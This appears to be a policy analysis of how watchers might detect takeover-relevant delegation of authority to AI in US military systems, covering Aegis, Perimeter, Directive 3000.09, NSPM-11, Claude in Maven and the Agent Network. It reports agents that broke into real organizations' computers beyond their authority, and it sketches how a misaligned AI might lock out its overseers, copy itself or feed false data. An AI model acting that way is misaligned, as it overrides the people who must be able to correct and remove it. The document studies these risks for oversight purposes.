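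Aegis, the combat system on US cruisers and destroyers, fires missiles that can hit targets more than 100 kilometers away. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, described Aegis's automatic mode in *Army of None* (2018). The crew writes rules for which tracked objects count as threats and switches the rules on. The system then fires on anything that matches them, though the crew can still stop it from firing.

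Landmines have operated under standing authority for longer than almost any other weapon. Mines from the Second World War still injure people in Egypt's western desert, and nobody can recall them by radio. Because a mine cannot move or choose a target, an AI could do almost nothing with one already in the ground. Some later American mines have a mechanism that destroys them after a set time of between four hours and 15 days, which limits their authority to that period.

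In 1957 President Dwight Eisenhower approved instructions that gave certain commanders standing authority to use nuclear weapons, without a new order from him, if an attack left no time or means to reach him. Detailed versions reached senior commanders in 1959. The arrangement outlasted his presidency, and in January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, warned John F. Kennedy that a subordinate who could not reach the president might start a nuclear war on his own initiative. The government released the key documents only decades later, so an outside observer at the time would probably have missed the arrangement.

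The Soviet Perimeter system, which became operational in the mid-1980s, gave part of a similar task to machines. According to David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), Soviet leaders would activate it in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the leadership, the authority to retaliate would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could launch rockets that would fly across the country and transmit launch orders to the remaining missiles. Soviet designers considered a version with no officers but did not deploy it. Accounts differ on some details, and Russia has published very little about the system.

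A loitering drone released for one sortie is the clearest case of authority for a single mission. Israel's Harpy circles for a few hours, searching for signals from enemy radars, and dives into one without an operator approving the target. It has more autonomy in choosing a target than many weapons that stay switched on for months, but that autonomy ends when it runs out of fuel.

The table compares these cases with the hypothetical planning system that can reassign drones, sensors and radio links across a region.

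| Case | How long the permission lasts | Area and targets | What starts an attack | How people can withdraw the permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, automatic mode | Until the crew changes the mode | Fast objects close to the ship | An object that fits preset criteria | The crew switches the gun off |
| Aegis, automatic mode | Until the crew changes the rules | Tracks within missile range that match the rules | A track that matches | The crew blocks firing |
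| Landmine without a timer | Years or decades | Whatever sets it off, at one spot | Pressure or another fixed trigger | Someone has to find the mine and clear it |
| US nuclear predelegation | Until a president changed it | Very wide | A commander's judgment that an attack had begun and the president was out of reach | A presidential order, if it could get through |
| Perimeter | Until leaders deactivated it after a crisis | Much of the Soviet arsenal | Signs of nuclear attack and lost contact, then a decision by officers | An order from leaders, if it could get through |
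| Loitering drone, one sortie | A few hours | One type of target in a search area | A signal that matches | The permission ends with the fuel |
| Hypothetical regional planner | Until someone withdraws it | Many units and networks | The system's own plan | An order, which becomes costlier to give as staff lose the skill to plan |

### Which parts separate the cases best

An alarm triggered by any open-ended permission would flag every real case in the table except the drone, including Phalanx, Aegis and the landmine, which are clearly routine by the definition used here. Phalanx is a short-range ship's gun of the kind already discussed. Aegis would be more dangerous if a misaligned AI controlled it, but its operators are on the same ship as its controls.

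The two nuclear cases are harder to classify. Eisenhower gave his permission to human officers, so it was not delegation to an AI. The same letters addressed to an AI system would clearly be takeover-relevant. Perimeter's automatic part could not launch anything, but a misaligned system in its place might have reported a false attack and cut the lines to Moscow, leaving a handful of officers to decide whether to launch based on its reports. A watcher would have been right to raise an alarm about that design, and even more so about the version without officers.

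Limits on area and targets are a better test than duration. They separate the nuclear cases from the ship defences and the mine, because a system with narrow physical reach cannot do much against people who want to remove it. Ease of withdrawal gives a mixed result. The landmine does worst on this test, although it is the least able to benefit from being hard to withdraw. Predelegation and Perimeter do badly for a more worrying reason, because both were meant to work when orders from the top could no longer get through. The authority would therefore be hardest to withdraw when it was most likely to be used.

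The power to start action probably separates the cases best. Every weapon in the table acts only on a trigger that people specified beforehand, such as an incoming missile, a footstep or a radar signal. Only the hypothetical planner acts on a plan of its own. This feature's likelihood ratio may be high because few routine military systems have needed it. More of them may need it in future for reasons unrelated to takeover, which would lower the ratio.

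A preset trigger limits a system only if the system cannot interpret it freely. "Fire when an object approaches faster than a certain speed" leaves little room for interpretation, but "act when the enemy shows hostile intent" leaves a great deal, and a system that judges intent in effect decides when to start. The commanders under Eisenhower's instructions were in that position, which troubled Bundy.

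These six old cases give a good reason not to raise an alarm based on duration alone. They were chosen because they are well known, and they cannot establish any likelihood ratios.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the U.S. Department of Defense reissued in 2023 to replace a 2012 version. Its central requirement is that designers let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot. In practice, according to Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, a person has to judge the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then operate by itself (cited in Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, a 2026 commentary for the Institute for Law & AI).

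Several of the directive's rules correspond to the parts of standing authority. Testing must give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions and, if it cannot, will stop or request more input from the operator. Operators need clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The department's ethical principles, which the directive applies to AI in weapons, also call for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways.

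The limits on time and area apply to each engagement, however, and the permission to start engagements lasts much longer. A weapon could finish every attack within minutes and still have authority to begin new ones for years. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. A substantial change in a weapon's algorithms, missions, environment or targets triggers a new review, but the directive's policy rules don't require one just because time has passed.

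Ship defences such as Phalanx mostly do not need that senior review. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships or bases against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they select equipment and not people as targets. The case comparison suggests that this exemption is reasonable for takeover risk.

Other exclusions are more of a problem. The directive does not cover mines, cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons. Mines matter little for takeover, but the regional planning system might fall outside the policy if officials decided that software that assigns drones is not a weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the think tank CSIS, proposes closing this gap by treating software as a weapon system in its own right if it combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike.

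The deputy secretary of defense may also waive the review for an urgent military need, according to Basumallik and colleagues. The defence policy act for fiscal year 2026 requires the department to notify the congressional defence committees of each waiver within 30 days, in an unclassified document that gives the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. This is one of the few places where US law makes officials state how long an exception is expected to last. That duration applies to the waiver and may not show how long the weapon itself can act without a new order.

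### The update ordered in June 2026

On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. One aim, as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week later, Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth in a letter how the department would limit the risks if a new version shortened testing or left commanders and operators less able to exercise judgment.

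The update was still pending on July 24, when Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complained that nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The deadline passed on September 3. No public text of a new version had turned up by early December, so it remains unclear whether the Pentagon has issued one or what it changed. The 2023 text is the latest available to the public.

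Members of Congress may learn of a change to the directive before the public does, because a law passed for fiscal year 2024 requires the department to brief the defence committees within 30 days of any change and explain the reasons. Legislators could then ask whether the directive still limits the time and area of engagements, and whether it still requires a new review when a weapon's missions change. Losing either rule would matter much more for the risk of takeover than faster paperwork would.

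### The targeting doctrine and the Pentagon's assurance

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine for joint targeting, the official procedure US forces use to decide what to fire at. The document is unclassified, but the department has not released it. Bloomberg News obtained a copy and quoted a new chapter on the future of targeting in a June report, which NDTV carried. The chapter describes current practice as "human in the loop", in which a person initiates actions. It predicts a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and adds that the speed of future warfare and rivals' progress may require completely autonomous systems.

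The Pentagon told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". This statement is compatible with the doctrine if the doctrine describes the future and the statement describes the present. But the statement can hardly be true if an automatic Phalanx counts as an AI technology, and officials can decide which decisions count as "critical".

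By the comparison above, this is the most relevant recent change in US policy because it concerns the power to start action. But the quoted passages do not define "action", which could cover anything from a second look by a satellite to a strike. The chapter is also about the future and does not authorize any particular system. Elsewhere, the document warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight and keeps commanders responsible for the effects and timing of operations.

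A watcher could reasonably log the doctrine and ask which systems may now initiate which actions, and whether the person monitoring them can stop an action before it takes effect. Outsiders cannot easily track the doctrine's wording because the latest public edition dates from 2018. On the same day as Bloomberg's report, the Pentagon announced that it was building a network of AI agents to support battle management and targeting. A watcher would learn far more from the terms on which those agents work than from the doctrine.

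### The Senate committee's provisions

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee included rules for autonomous weapons and military AI in its draft of the annual defense policy act. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the rules largely endorse such weapons and urge the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. They would also write the directive's review process into law, making it harder for a defense secretary to drop.

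The draft deals most fully with withdrawing authority. Systems would need human supervision, a way for people to intervene or end an operation, and fail-safes that allow manual control. The department would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a central repository would collect failures, unintended behavior and near misses. Those records could help observers with access to them see how a system uses its authority, as well as what it is formally allowed to do. However, the office that would oversee much of the testing faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

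The text's one firm limit on the power to start action would forbid the use of AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". That would rule out the version of Perimeter without officers, but might not rule out the one the Soviet Union built, in which the automatic part passed authority to people who then decided. The ban does not cover nuclear targeting, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would address. For conventional weapons, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports a ban on lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", which mostly repeats the directive.

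None of the provisions that these two outlets describe limits how long a permission may last. The committee also adopted parts of a related bill by Senator Mark Kelly, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. The bill defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated", can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This definition does not mention duration, so it covers both a drone activated for two hours and a gun activated for two years.

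The provisions are not law. The committee reported the bill on June 15, but a full Senate vote to begin debate failed on July 14, and the Senate had not taken the bill up again by mid-November, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). The House passed its own version on July 22, and committee staff have been negotiating a compromise. If Congress does not finish by January 3, 2027, both bills expire. The Senate's other autonomy proposals may not survive the talks either. In early December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported doubts about whether the bill would back the planned Autonomous Warfare Command.

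### British and Chinese policy

*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), from Britain's Ministry of Defence, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can supervise a system in real time or set its operating limits in advance. The second option would allow standing authority within those limits, so a watcher would want to know who can change them and how often anyone reviews them. The Russian news site 72news.ru has one line about a Financial Times report that Britain may let AI choose targets in war, which is too little evidence to show that the policy has changed.

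China has addressed withdrawal more directly. In papers for United Nations talks in 2018 and 2022, it listed five features of the autonomous weapons it considers unacceptable: they are lethal, they operate without any human control, they kill indiscriminately, people cannot stop them once they have started, and they can learn and expand their functions beyond what people expect. The last two would worry someone watching for takeover. But China appears to consider a weapon unacceptable only if it has all five features. On that reading, a weapon that people can switch off is acceptable however long it stays on and whatever it may start, and almost no weapon that a military would want to buy is unacceptable.

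### Repeated short permissions

An official who wanted to avoid an alarm could replace an open-ended permission with one that lasts a day and renew it every morning. This may also happen without bad faith, if a system receives a new mission each time the last one ends and the staff stop thinking about the renewal. In the 1960s, the US Air Force similarly kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air around the clock for years by sending up one crew after another, though each flight lasted about a day.

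This objection is right about many permissions, and it means that a watcher cannot rely on a permission's stated length. A renewal protects people only to the extent that it is likely to stop a permission that ought to stop. Suppose an official reviews a dangerous permission every week, and each review independently has a 5% chance of ending it. The permission has about a 7% chance of lasting a year. If each review has a 0.1% chance of ending it, that rises to 95%, and the weekly renewal is close to a formality. In practice the reviews would not be independent, because an official who overlooks a problem in March will probably overlook it in April too, so the true chance of lasting a year would usually be higher than these figures.

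If a watcher with access to the renewal records finds that nobody has refused or narrowed a renewal in two years, the reviews may be a formality, though every request may have deserved approval. An auditor could find out by mixing in a few requests that should fail, such as one that covers ten times the usual area. The watcher could also check whether the system loses its passwords, memory and connections between missions. If it keeps them all, the end of a mission changes little for a system that does not intend to obey.

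A misaligned system does not need to hold a power continuously, as long as it can predict when it will hold it next. A permission that covers every weekday is almost as useful to it as one that covers the whole year. Someone monitoring the system could therefore add up the days on which it held a given power over a year, and treat an unbroken or predictable series as one standing authority. This method would suit waivers of the Pentagon's weapons review, since each notice to Congress has to state an expected duration and a legislator's staff could add up the durations.

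Counting the series as one authority also keeps a watcher from letting 52 weekly renewals pass because each looks trivial. That would be a small version of Wohlstetter's slow Pearl Harbor. It is better to compare each renewal with the day before the first permission, when people still did the work, than with the previous renewal.

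## General-purpose models compared with single-function systems

A system that cannot plan how to use its powers may pose little danger of takeover, even if it has held them for years. Outsiders can seldom measure how well a military system plans, but they can often find out whether it runs on a general-purpose model (an AI model that can do many unrelated tasks) or on software written for one function. That difference might help them tell takeover-relevant steps from routine ones.

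### What a missile seeker cannot do

A missile's seeker, the part that finds the target, can guide the missile into an aircraft and kill everyone aboard. But it cannot reason about who ordered the launch, who might forbid the next one, or what else the missile could do in its few minutes of flight. If the designers made a mistake, the missile hits the wrong aircraft or nothing, but the seeker gains no further power.

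A general-purpose model can plan across tasks. One that reads intelligence, drafts orders and schedules supplies could use what it learns in one job to get something done in another. It might also pursue an aim nobody specified, because developers shape a model's aims only indirectly, through training. It can use any tools people connect to it, including ones its developers never considered. With an email account it can write to people, and with a command line it can write and run software.

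Copies of one model can also fail together. Suppose a force runs ten systems, each with a 1% chance of turning against its operators in a given year. If the systems run on ten unrelated models, the chance that at least one turns is about 10%, but the chance that all ten do is negligible. If they all run on one model, and any flaw affects every copy in the same way, both chances are 1%. Sharing a model makes failures less frequent but much worse, because people would have no unaffected system to help them respond.

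Flaws can pass from one model to the next. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, describes rare strings of letters that made both GPT-2 and GPT-3, two generations of OpenAI's language models, give bizarre answers. This malfunction had nothing to do with the models' aims, but it suggests that replacing a model with its successor may not remove a flaw.

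Some definitions of losing control of AI specifically mention general-purpose systems. Stix and colleagues quote one from RAND and another from a statement that experts signed in Shanghai in 2025. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's definition requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". Anyone who uses one of the narrower definitions will find general-purpose models in nearly every dangerous case, but only because the definition excludes other systems.

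Single-function systems can still matter because a misaligned general-purpose model could use them as tools. A misaligned planner with permission to launch missiles could use their seekers, and one without that permission might feed false data to a simpler system that has it. Watchers who find no general-purpose model in a step should therefore be less concerned, but still somewhat concerned.

### Generality, reach and permission

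Stix and colleagues largely set aside what a model is capable of, because researchers disagree about which capabilities could lead to a loss of control, and at what level. They concentrate on three things that people can decide from outside:

- Deployment context is the environment a system works in together with its use there.
- Affordances are the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world, such as internet access, the ability to run code, or the ability to prompt other AI systems.
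- Permissions are the authorizations that determine which of those opportunities it may use.

A military AI system that only scans and transcribes old documents could run on the same model as one in active use for targeting. An observer who considered only how general the model is would therefore treat the two systems alike.

Reach, the range of weapons, units and networks that a system can direct or change, depends mainly on affordances. It differs from permission because a system may have a connection it is not allowed to use, or permission to do something it has no means of doing. In one of the report's examples, an AI system can read a social media site but may not post there. This limit is fairly strong if the site's software blocks posting, but if it is only an instruction to the model, it depends on the model's obedience, which people could not count on if the model were misaligned.

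The report advises giving a system only the affordances and permissions its task requires. It predicts that this restraint will weaken as more capable models make wider access more profitable and rivals push each other to grant it. It argues that some malfunction would then be very likely to cause a loss of control eventually.

That last step needs more support. A constant 1% yearly chance would add up to 63% over a century, but if the chance started at 1% and halved every year as people improved their safeguards, the total would never exceed 2%. Stix and colleagues do not estimate these chances, and their argument doesn't rule out the second case. Their advice about access is sensible in either case.

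### Office work on GenAI.mil

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to commercial AI models, in December 2025. *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (DefenseScoop, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, as saying that the platform had 1.5 million users by June 2026 and that they used AI every day. Daily use by that many people seems doubtful, because the department's AI office soon reported that just over 1.6 million people had ever used the platform (CDAO, 2026).

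The models mostly do office work. Michael's examples were writing a job description and drafting a yearly report to Congress in five hours instead of 200. Staff can also build agents, which carry out tasks that users give them. An official said in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026) that staff built 100,000 agents in about two weeks.

An agent on GenAI.mil may start the steps of a task once someone has assigned it. It can access documents and office software, at first only on unclassified networks. Michael told Bloomberg Government (*Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work*, 2026) that classified and top-secret networks would follow. None of these accounts describes an agent on the platform that can direct a weapon or a military unit.

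If each new agent counts as a delegation step, an alarm that responded to general-purpose models would have gone off 100,000 times in those two weeks. The table shows how wide adoption makes this feature a weaker signal. It assumes, for illustration, that 95% of takeover-relevant steps involve a general-purpose model and that the base rate is 2 in 1,000.

| Share of routine steps with a general-purpose model | Likelihood ratio if a step has one | Chance of danger if it has one | Chance of danger if it has none |
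|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5 | 1.9% | 1 in 9,000 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 0.4% | 1 in 5,000 |
| 90% | 1.06 | 0.2% | 1 in 1,000 |

Finding a general-purpose model is moderately strong evidence of growing autonomy when few routine steps involve one, but almost no evidence when nearly all of them do. The Pentagon is moving toward the second situation. Stanley (2026), who heads its AI office, told a House subcommittee in May that the question was how to scale AI-enabled warfighting to more than three million users.

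The fact that a step doesn't involve a general-purpose model is still a useful reason to set it aside, though less so as adoption of these models grows. For example, a watcher could fairly safely drop a new missile seeker from the list.

GenAI.mil could still become more important without a change of model. Michael expects its simple uses to grow into more sophisticated ones, and *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that AI tools become normal as they spread through office and operational systems. If an office agent were connected to a system that assigns drones, staff might regard the connection as one more feature of a familiar product, but a watcher should record it as a new step.

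### Claude in the Maven Smart System

Targeting is a much more serious use. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines data from satellites, surveillance and other intelligence to help commanders plan operations. During the US campaign against Iran that began on February 28, 2026, the system included Claude, a general-purpose model from Anthropic.

Accounts of Claude's role in US targeting differ. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that US Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Decoder, citing the Washington Post, reports that "the system" suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them, but "the system" could mean Maven as a whole. Forecast International, in *AI in Iran* (2026), considers Maven more important and thinks it a mistake to treat Claude as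 the main driver of targeting.

Officials' accounts of AI's role in targeting also differ. Michael said in June that skilled teams draw up target lists "independent of AI", and that AI can help decide when to strike, given the weather and the position of friendly forces. But Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reported that senior officials had said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Both accounts could be true if Michael used "AI" to mean only language models and the senior officials also meant Maven's other software. The Soufan Center (2026) noted early in the war that the details of Claude's use were not public.

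All of these accounts say that the model analyzed data and made suggestions, and none describes it as authorized to start a strike. It could draw on a lot of classified information, but it could influence weapons only through the officers who read its output.

A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but this does not show how long those officers spent on each, because many people can review targets at once. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions that AI speeds up (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). An officer with a minute to approve a suggestion might catch an obvious mistake but would be unlikely to notice a subtle pattern in what the model left out.

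This use was probably still routine by the definition that matters for takeover. If officers had discovered that Claude was misaligned, they could have stopped reading its suggestions, and it would then have had no way to use force against them. It could still have done terrible harm before they noticed. On the first day of the war, a strike hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, mostly students. US officials told the New York Times that an investigation had found the United States responsible. Such a disaster calls for a different alarm, about harm to civilians, whatever part software may have played.

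The answer would change if the force could no longer plan strikes without the model, because the model would then have some of a commander's power even if it only gave advice.

### The Agent Network

On June 25, 2026, the Pentagon announced a system that could bring general-purpose models closer to command. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes AI agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". The three regional commands for the Pacific, Europe, and Central and South America are partners in the project. Its contractors include Palantir and Lumbra, a company whose software coordinates AI systems.

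The agents are apparently allowed to start some tasks themselves. They scan continuously, without anyone requesting each search, and must decide which developments deserve a commander's attention. According to the announcement, the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and leaves every decision to commanders. If this is accurate, the agents can start an analysis or an alert, but not an attack.

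It is much less clear how much access the agents have. The announcement mentions only reading operational systems, not changing them. But MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* adds that the agents will speed up tasks that now require people to coordinate across systems and teams. An agent might do this by writing a message for an officer to send, or by sending instructions to the other systems itself. The public descriptions fit both, but the second would be far more useful to a misaligned AI.

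The network might also be less advanced than its announcement suggests. It is one of the department's priority AI projects, and Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the department had missed its July deadline for demonstrating them and had not reported on their progress. A watcher who raised a strong alarm in June would have based it on a press release. It would have been reasonable then, and still is, to ask in writing which systems the agents can change.

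### The power to task other systems

A model's reach is a better candidate than its generality for separating dangerous steps from routine ones, because most users of a general-purpose model don't need it to direct anything. The most important kind of reach is the power to give other systems instructions that they carry out, since a model with this power can be dangerous without weapons of its own.

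The table ranks several kinds of access by how much they would help a misaligned AI. The last column covers the case where people have discovered the problem and are trying to remove the system.

| Access to other systems | Example | Use against people trying to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Read their data | An office agent that summarizes reports | It may learn their plans |
| Recommend what they should do | A model that ranks targets | It can mislead people who still trust it |
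| Give them tasks | An agent that sends a drone to look at something | It can direct machines until someone breaks the connection |
| Change their software or permissions | An agent with administrator rights on a network | It may lock people out or copy itself elsewhere |

Some cases of one machine tasking another are ordinary. *Securing America's Decision Advantage* (Tadross and Jonker, 2026), a proposal from the AI company Scale AI, describes a network in which a crude sensor detects something unusual and software immediately directs a better sensor to look. One machine therefore controls another without anyone approving the instruction. But the software can only point sensors, and an army that automated this for every camera around a base would hardly be closer to an AI takeover.

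A watcher therefore has to ask how far a system's power to task other systems extends. Suppose, for illustration, that 2 in 1,000 steps are takeover-relevant, and that 80% of those steps and 10% of routine ones let a system task some other system. The likelihood ratio is 8, so a step that does this has a 1.6% chance of being takeover-relevant. Suppose also that 60% of takeover-relevant steps but only 0.5% of routine ones let the system task weapons or drones belonging to several units. The ratio is then 120, and the chance is 19%. This stricter test misses 40% of takeover-relevant steps instead of 20%, but its alarms are about 12 times as likely to be correct.

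Wider adoption could make this feature less informative too. If armies came to rely on AI to coordinate drones, and the share of routine steps that met the stricter test rose from 0.5% to 5%, the ratio would drop to 12. But reach has another advantage, because removing a connection reduces the danger itself, whereas replacing one general-purpose model with another may not.

AI may gain wide reach sooner by defending computer networks than by commanding weapons. By October 2026, a US Army Cyber Command task force had "mapped out" an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents, with roles such as network analyst (*ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026)). This does not show that the team was in use, and an agent that only reads logs has little reach. But network defenders often need to change settings and disconnect machines, and an agent with those powers could also use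 them to keep people out, a risk that an alarm limited to weapons would miss.

AI agents can also assign tasks to other agents. In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, Nichols (2026) argues that the US military should organize agents as subordinates under human commanders. The agents would act on a commander's general intent even when out of contact with him, using models that military units control themselves. Nichols has tried organizing agents this way at home, where dozens of them search for underpriced computer hardware.

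His proposal would help with control in some ways, because each agent would have to qualify on real tasks and a named commander would be responsible for the risk. But an agent that acts on a commander's intent has to decide what the commander would want, and it would have the most freedom when nobody could correct it. Nichols also gives a reason for caution about qualification. In METR's published tests of AI models, Claude Mythos Preview, a more recent Anthropic model, solved a 30-hour robotics task on all six attempts but failed twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. Good performance on one task doesn't reliably predict performance on another, so a general-purpose model is harder to certify than a missile seeker.

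### Fast adoption and controllability in NSPM-11

US policy favors both wider use of general-purpose models and firmer government control over them. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also ordered the update to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, told national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay". It gave them 120 days to revise their purchasing rules so they can quickly bring in new models from several vendors.

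The memorandum blames earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". Buying from several companies should make it less likely that one flaw affects every system. But the document also tells agencies to share AI technologies across missions where possible and to set up exchanges for sharing models. If most agencies then chose the same model, a single flaw in it could still affect much of the force, even if the military had many suppliers.

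One standard requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behavior so that it pursues given objectives, and controllability as the ability to monitor what a system does and "take corrective action as needed". A system that met both definitions in all circumstances would be very hard to use for a takeover, so the standard is useful. But showing that a system meets the standard is difficult, because a model that behaves well in tests may behave differently when it has more access.

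Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum names no office responsible for this assurance and directs no money to it. It does order several agencies to write a joint strategy for managing AI risk and to propose standard testing methods, also within 120 days, but this spreads responsibility widely. Meanwhile, the department's 30-day target for deploying new models leaves little time to look for rare failures.

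### The vendor clause and the dispute with Anthropic

NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system that US forces depend on, or "disable or degrade" it. No company may materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, subject to waivers of up to a year. In its briefing *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring interprets this as covering companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

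The clause followed a dispute that began in February. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused, and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, which led to a ban on Claude in defence work. According to the Soufan Center, Central Command nevertheless used Claude within hours in strikes on Tehran. The Pentagon allowed six months to phase it out.

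In August a federal judge in California ruled that the designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25 an appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing tasks the Pentagon considered authorized. The majority did not doubt the company's good intentions but held that the law does not require a bad motive.

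The dissenting judge did not think the law covered a company that enforces its limits openly, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. In October, Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, and on November 18 the government urged it to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

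The clause arguably protects military command. A company that could switch off a planning system during a battle would have power over soldiers' lives without answering to voters or to the chain of command. An enemy that broke into the company could also switch the system off. The clause might also reduce one takeover risk, since without it a misaligned AI inside the company could change every military copy through a routine update.

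Preventing a vendor from disabling military copies of its model can be seen as removing an outside safeguard. The vendor sees how the model behaves for many customers and may be the first to discover a dangerous flaw, but it would have to persuade officials to act, and they may be reluctant to lose a system in wartime. Restrictions trained into the model are another safeguard. They are present in every copy and need no action from the vendor, but they also make the model less obedient to its users, so a commander may reasonably see them as a loss of control.

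The clause matters less for takeover if officers can still cut off a system quickly, by a route the system doesn't control, once the vendor's switch is gone. In that case the vendor's switch adds only a little safety. Otherwise, it may have been the only one that worked. A watcher should therefore ask for evidence of the government's own cutoff, such as the date and result of the last test. The clause applies to all the AI systems that US forces depend on, so it does not single out any step as dangerous.

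The dispute also produced some evidence about dependence. The Pentagon's leaders wanted Claude gone, yet in late September the department was apparently still removing it. This suggests that ending a general-purpose model's role can take months even when the model does not resist. It does not show that officers could not have switched Claude off in an emergency, since a planned phase-out gives staff time to find replacements. The Pentagon has since widened its choice of suppliers, and SOFX's *Pentagon Signs AI Deals With Eight Tech Giants for Classified Military Networks* (2026) lists eight companies that signed agreements in May, not including Anthropic.

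### Agents that exceeded their authority

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed cases in which their AI agents took unauthorized actions. In some, agents being tested on hacking skills broke into the computers of real organizations outside the test. The largest case involved hundreds of agents, according to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

These cases support part of the argument for watching generality. The agents found uses for their tools that their operators had not intended, which a missile seeker could not do, and many of the agents acted together. The cases also show why a watcher should give more weight to what a system can reach than to what it is permitted to do. The agents had no permission to enter those computers, but their connection let them try.

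The cases are weaker evidence about military use. None of the disclosed break-ins involved a military command system, and agents in a hacking test are supposed to attack computers, so their behavior may be a poor guide to how an agent that schedules supplies would behave. The disclosures also omit how many similar agents stayed within their limits, so nobody can calculate a rate from them. As far as the companies reported, none of the agents tried to take lasting control of anything. Stix and colleagues, who wrote before these incidents, use the term "deviation" for events that cause limited harm and that people can contain easily. Most of the 2026 cases probably fit that definition, although they add that some deviations could be early warnings of more serious events.

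Like signs of scheming, the incidents raise the expected harm from a miss but give less help in deciding which permissions are dangerous.

Separate networks would limit some of these problems. Michael said the department does secret work in a cloud isolated from other systems, and an agent there could not easily attack a company on the internet. It might still reach other military systems on the same network, and outsiders would be less likely to hear about it.

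Officials might not count it as an incident if an agent did its job well by taking over a system it had no permission to use. NSPM-11 defines "AI incident response" in terms of degraded performance and lost or leaked data, and such a takeover might cause neither. The Senate committee's draft, which would make the Pentagon collect reports of unintended behavior, comes closer to covering that case.

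## What combining the features gains and what it misses

Standing authority, a general-purpose model and the power to task other systems are probably all more common in takeover-relevant steps than in routine ones, but none of them justifies a strong alarm on its own. A watcher can do better by combining them, though how much better depends on the rule used and on how often harmless systems have the same combination. Some routes to a takeover would escape every such rule because they involve no delegation step to score.

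### Requiring every feature or any one

Suppose that 2 in 1,000 steps are takeover-relevant and that the features occur at the rates below. All the rates are illustrative. They make standing authority look more useful than it did in the earlier example, where 60% of routine steps had it.

| Feature | Takeover-relevant steps with it | Routine steps with it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing authority | 80% | 20% | 4 |
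| General-purpose model | 90% | 30% | 3 |
| Power to task other systems | 70% | 2% | 35 |

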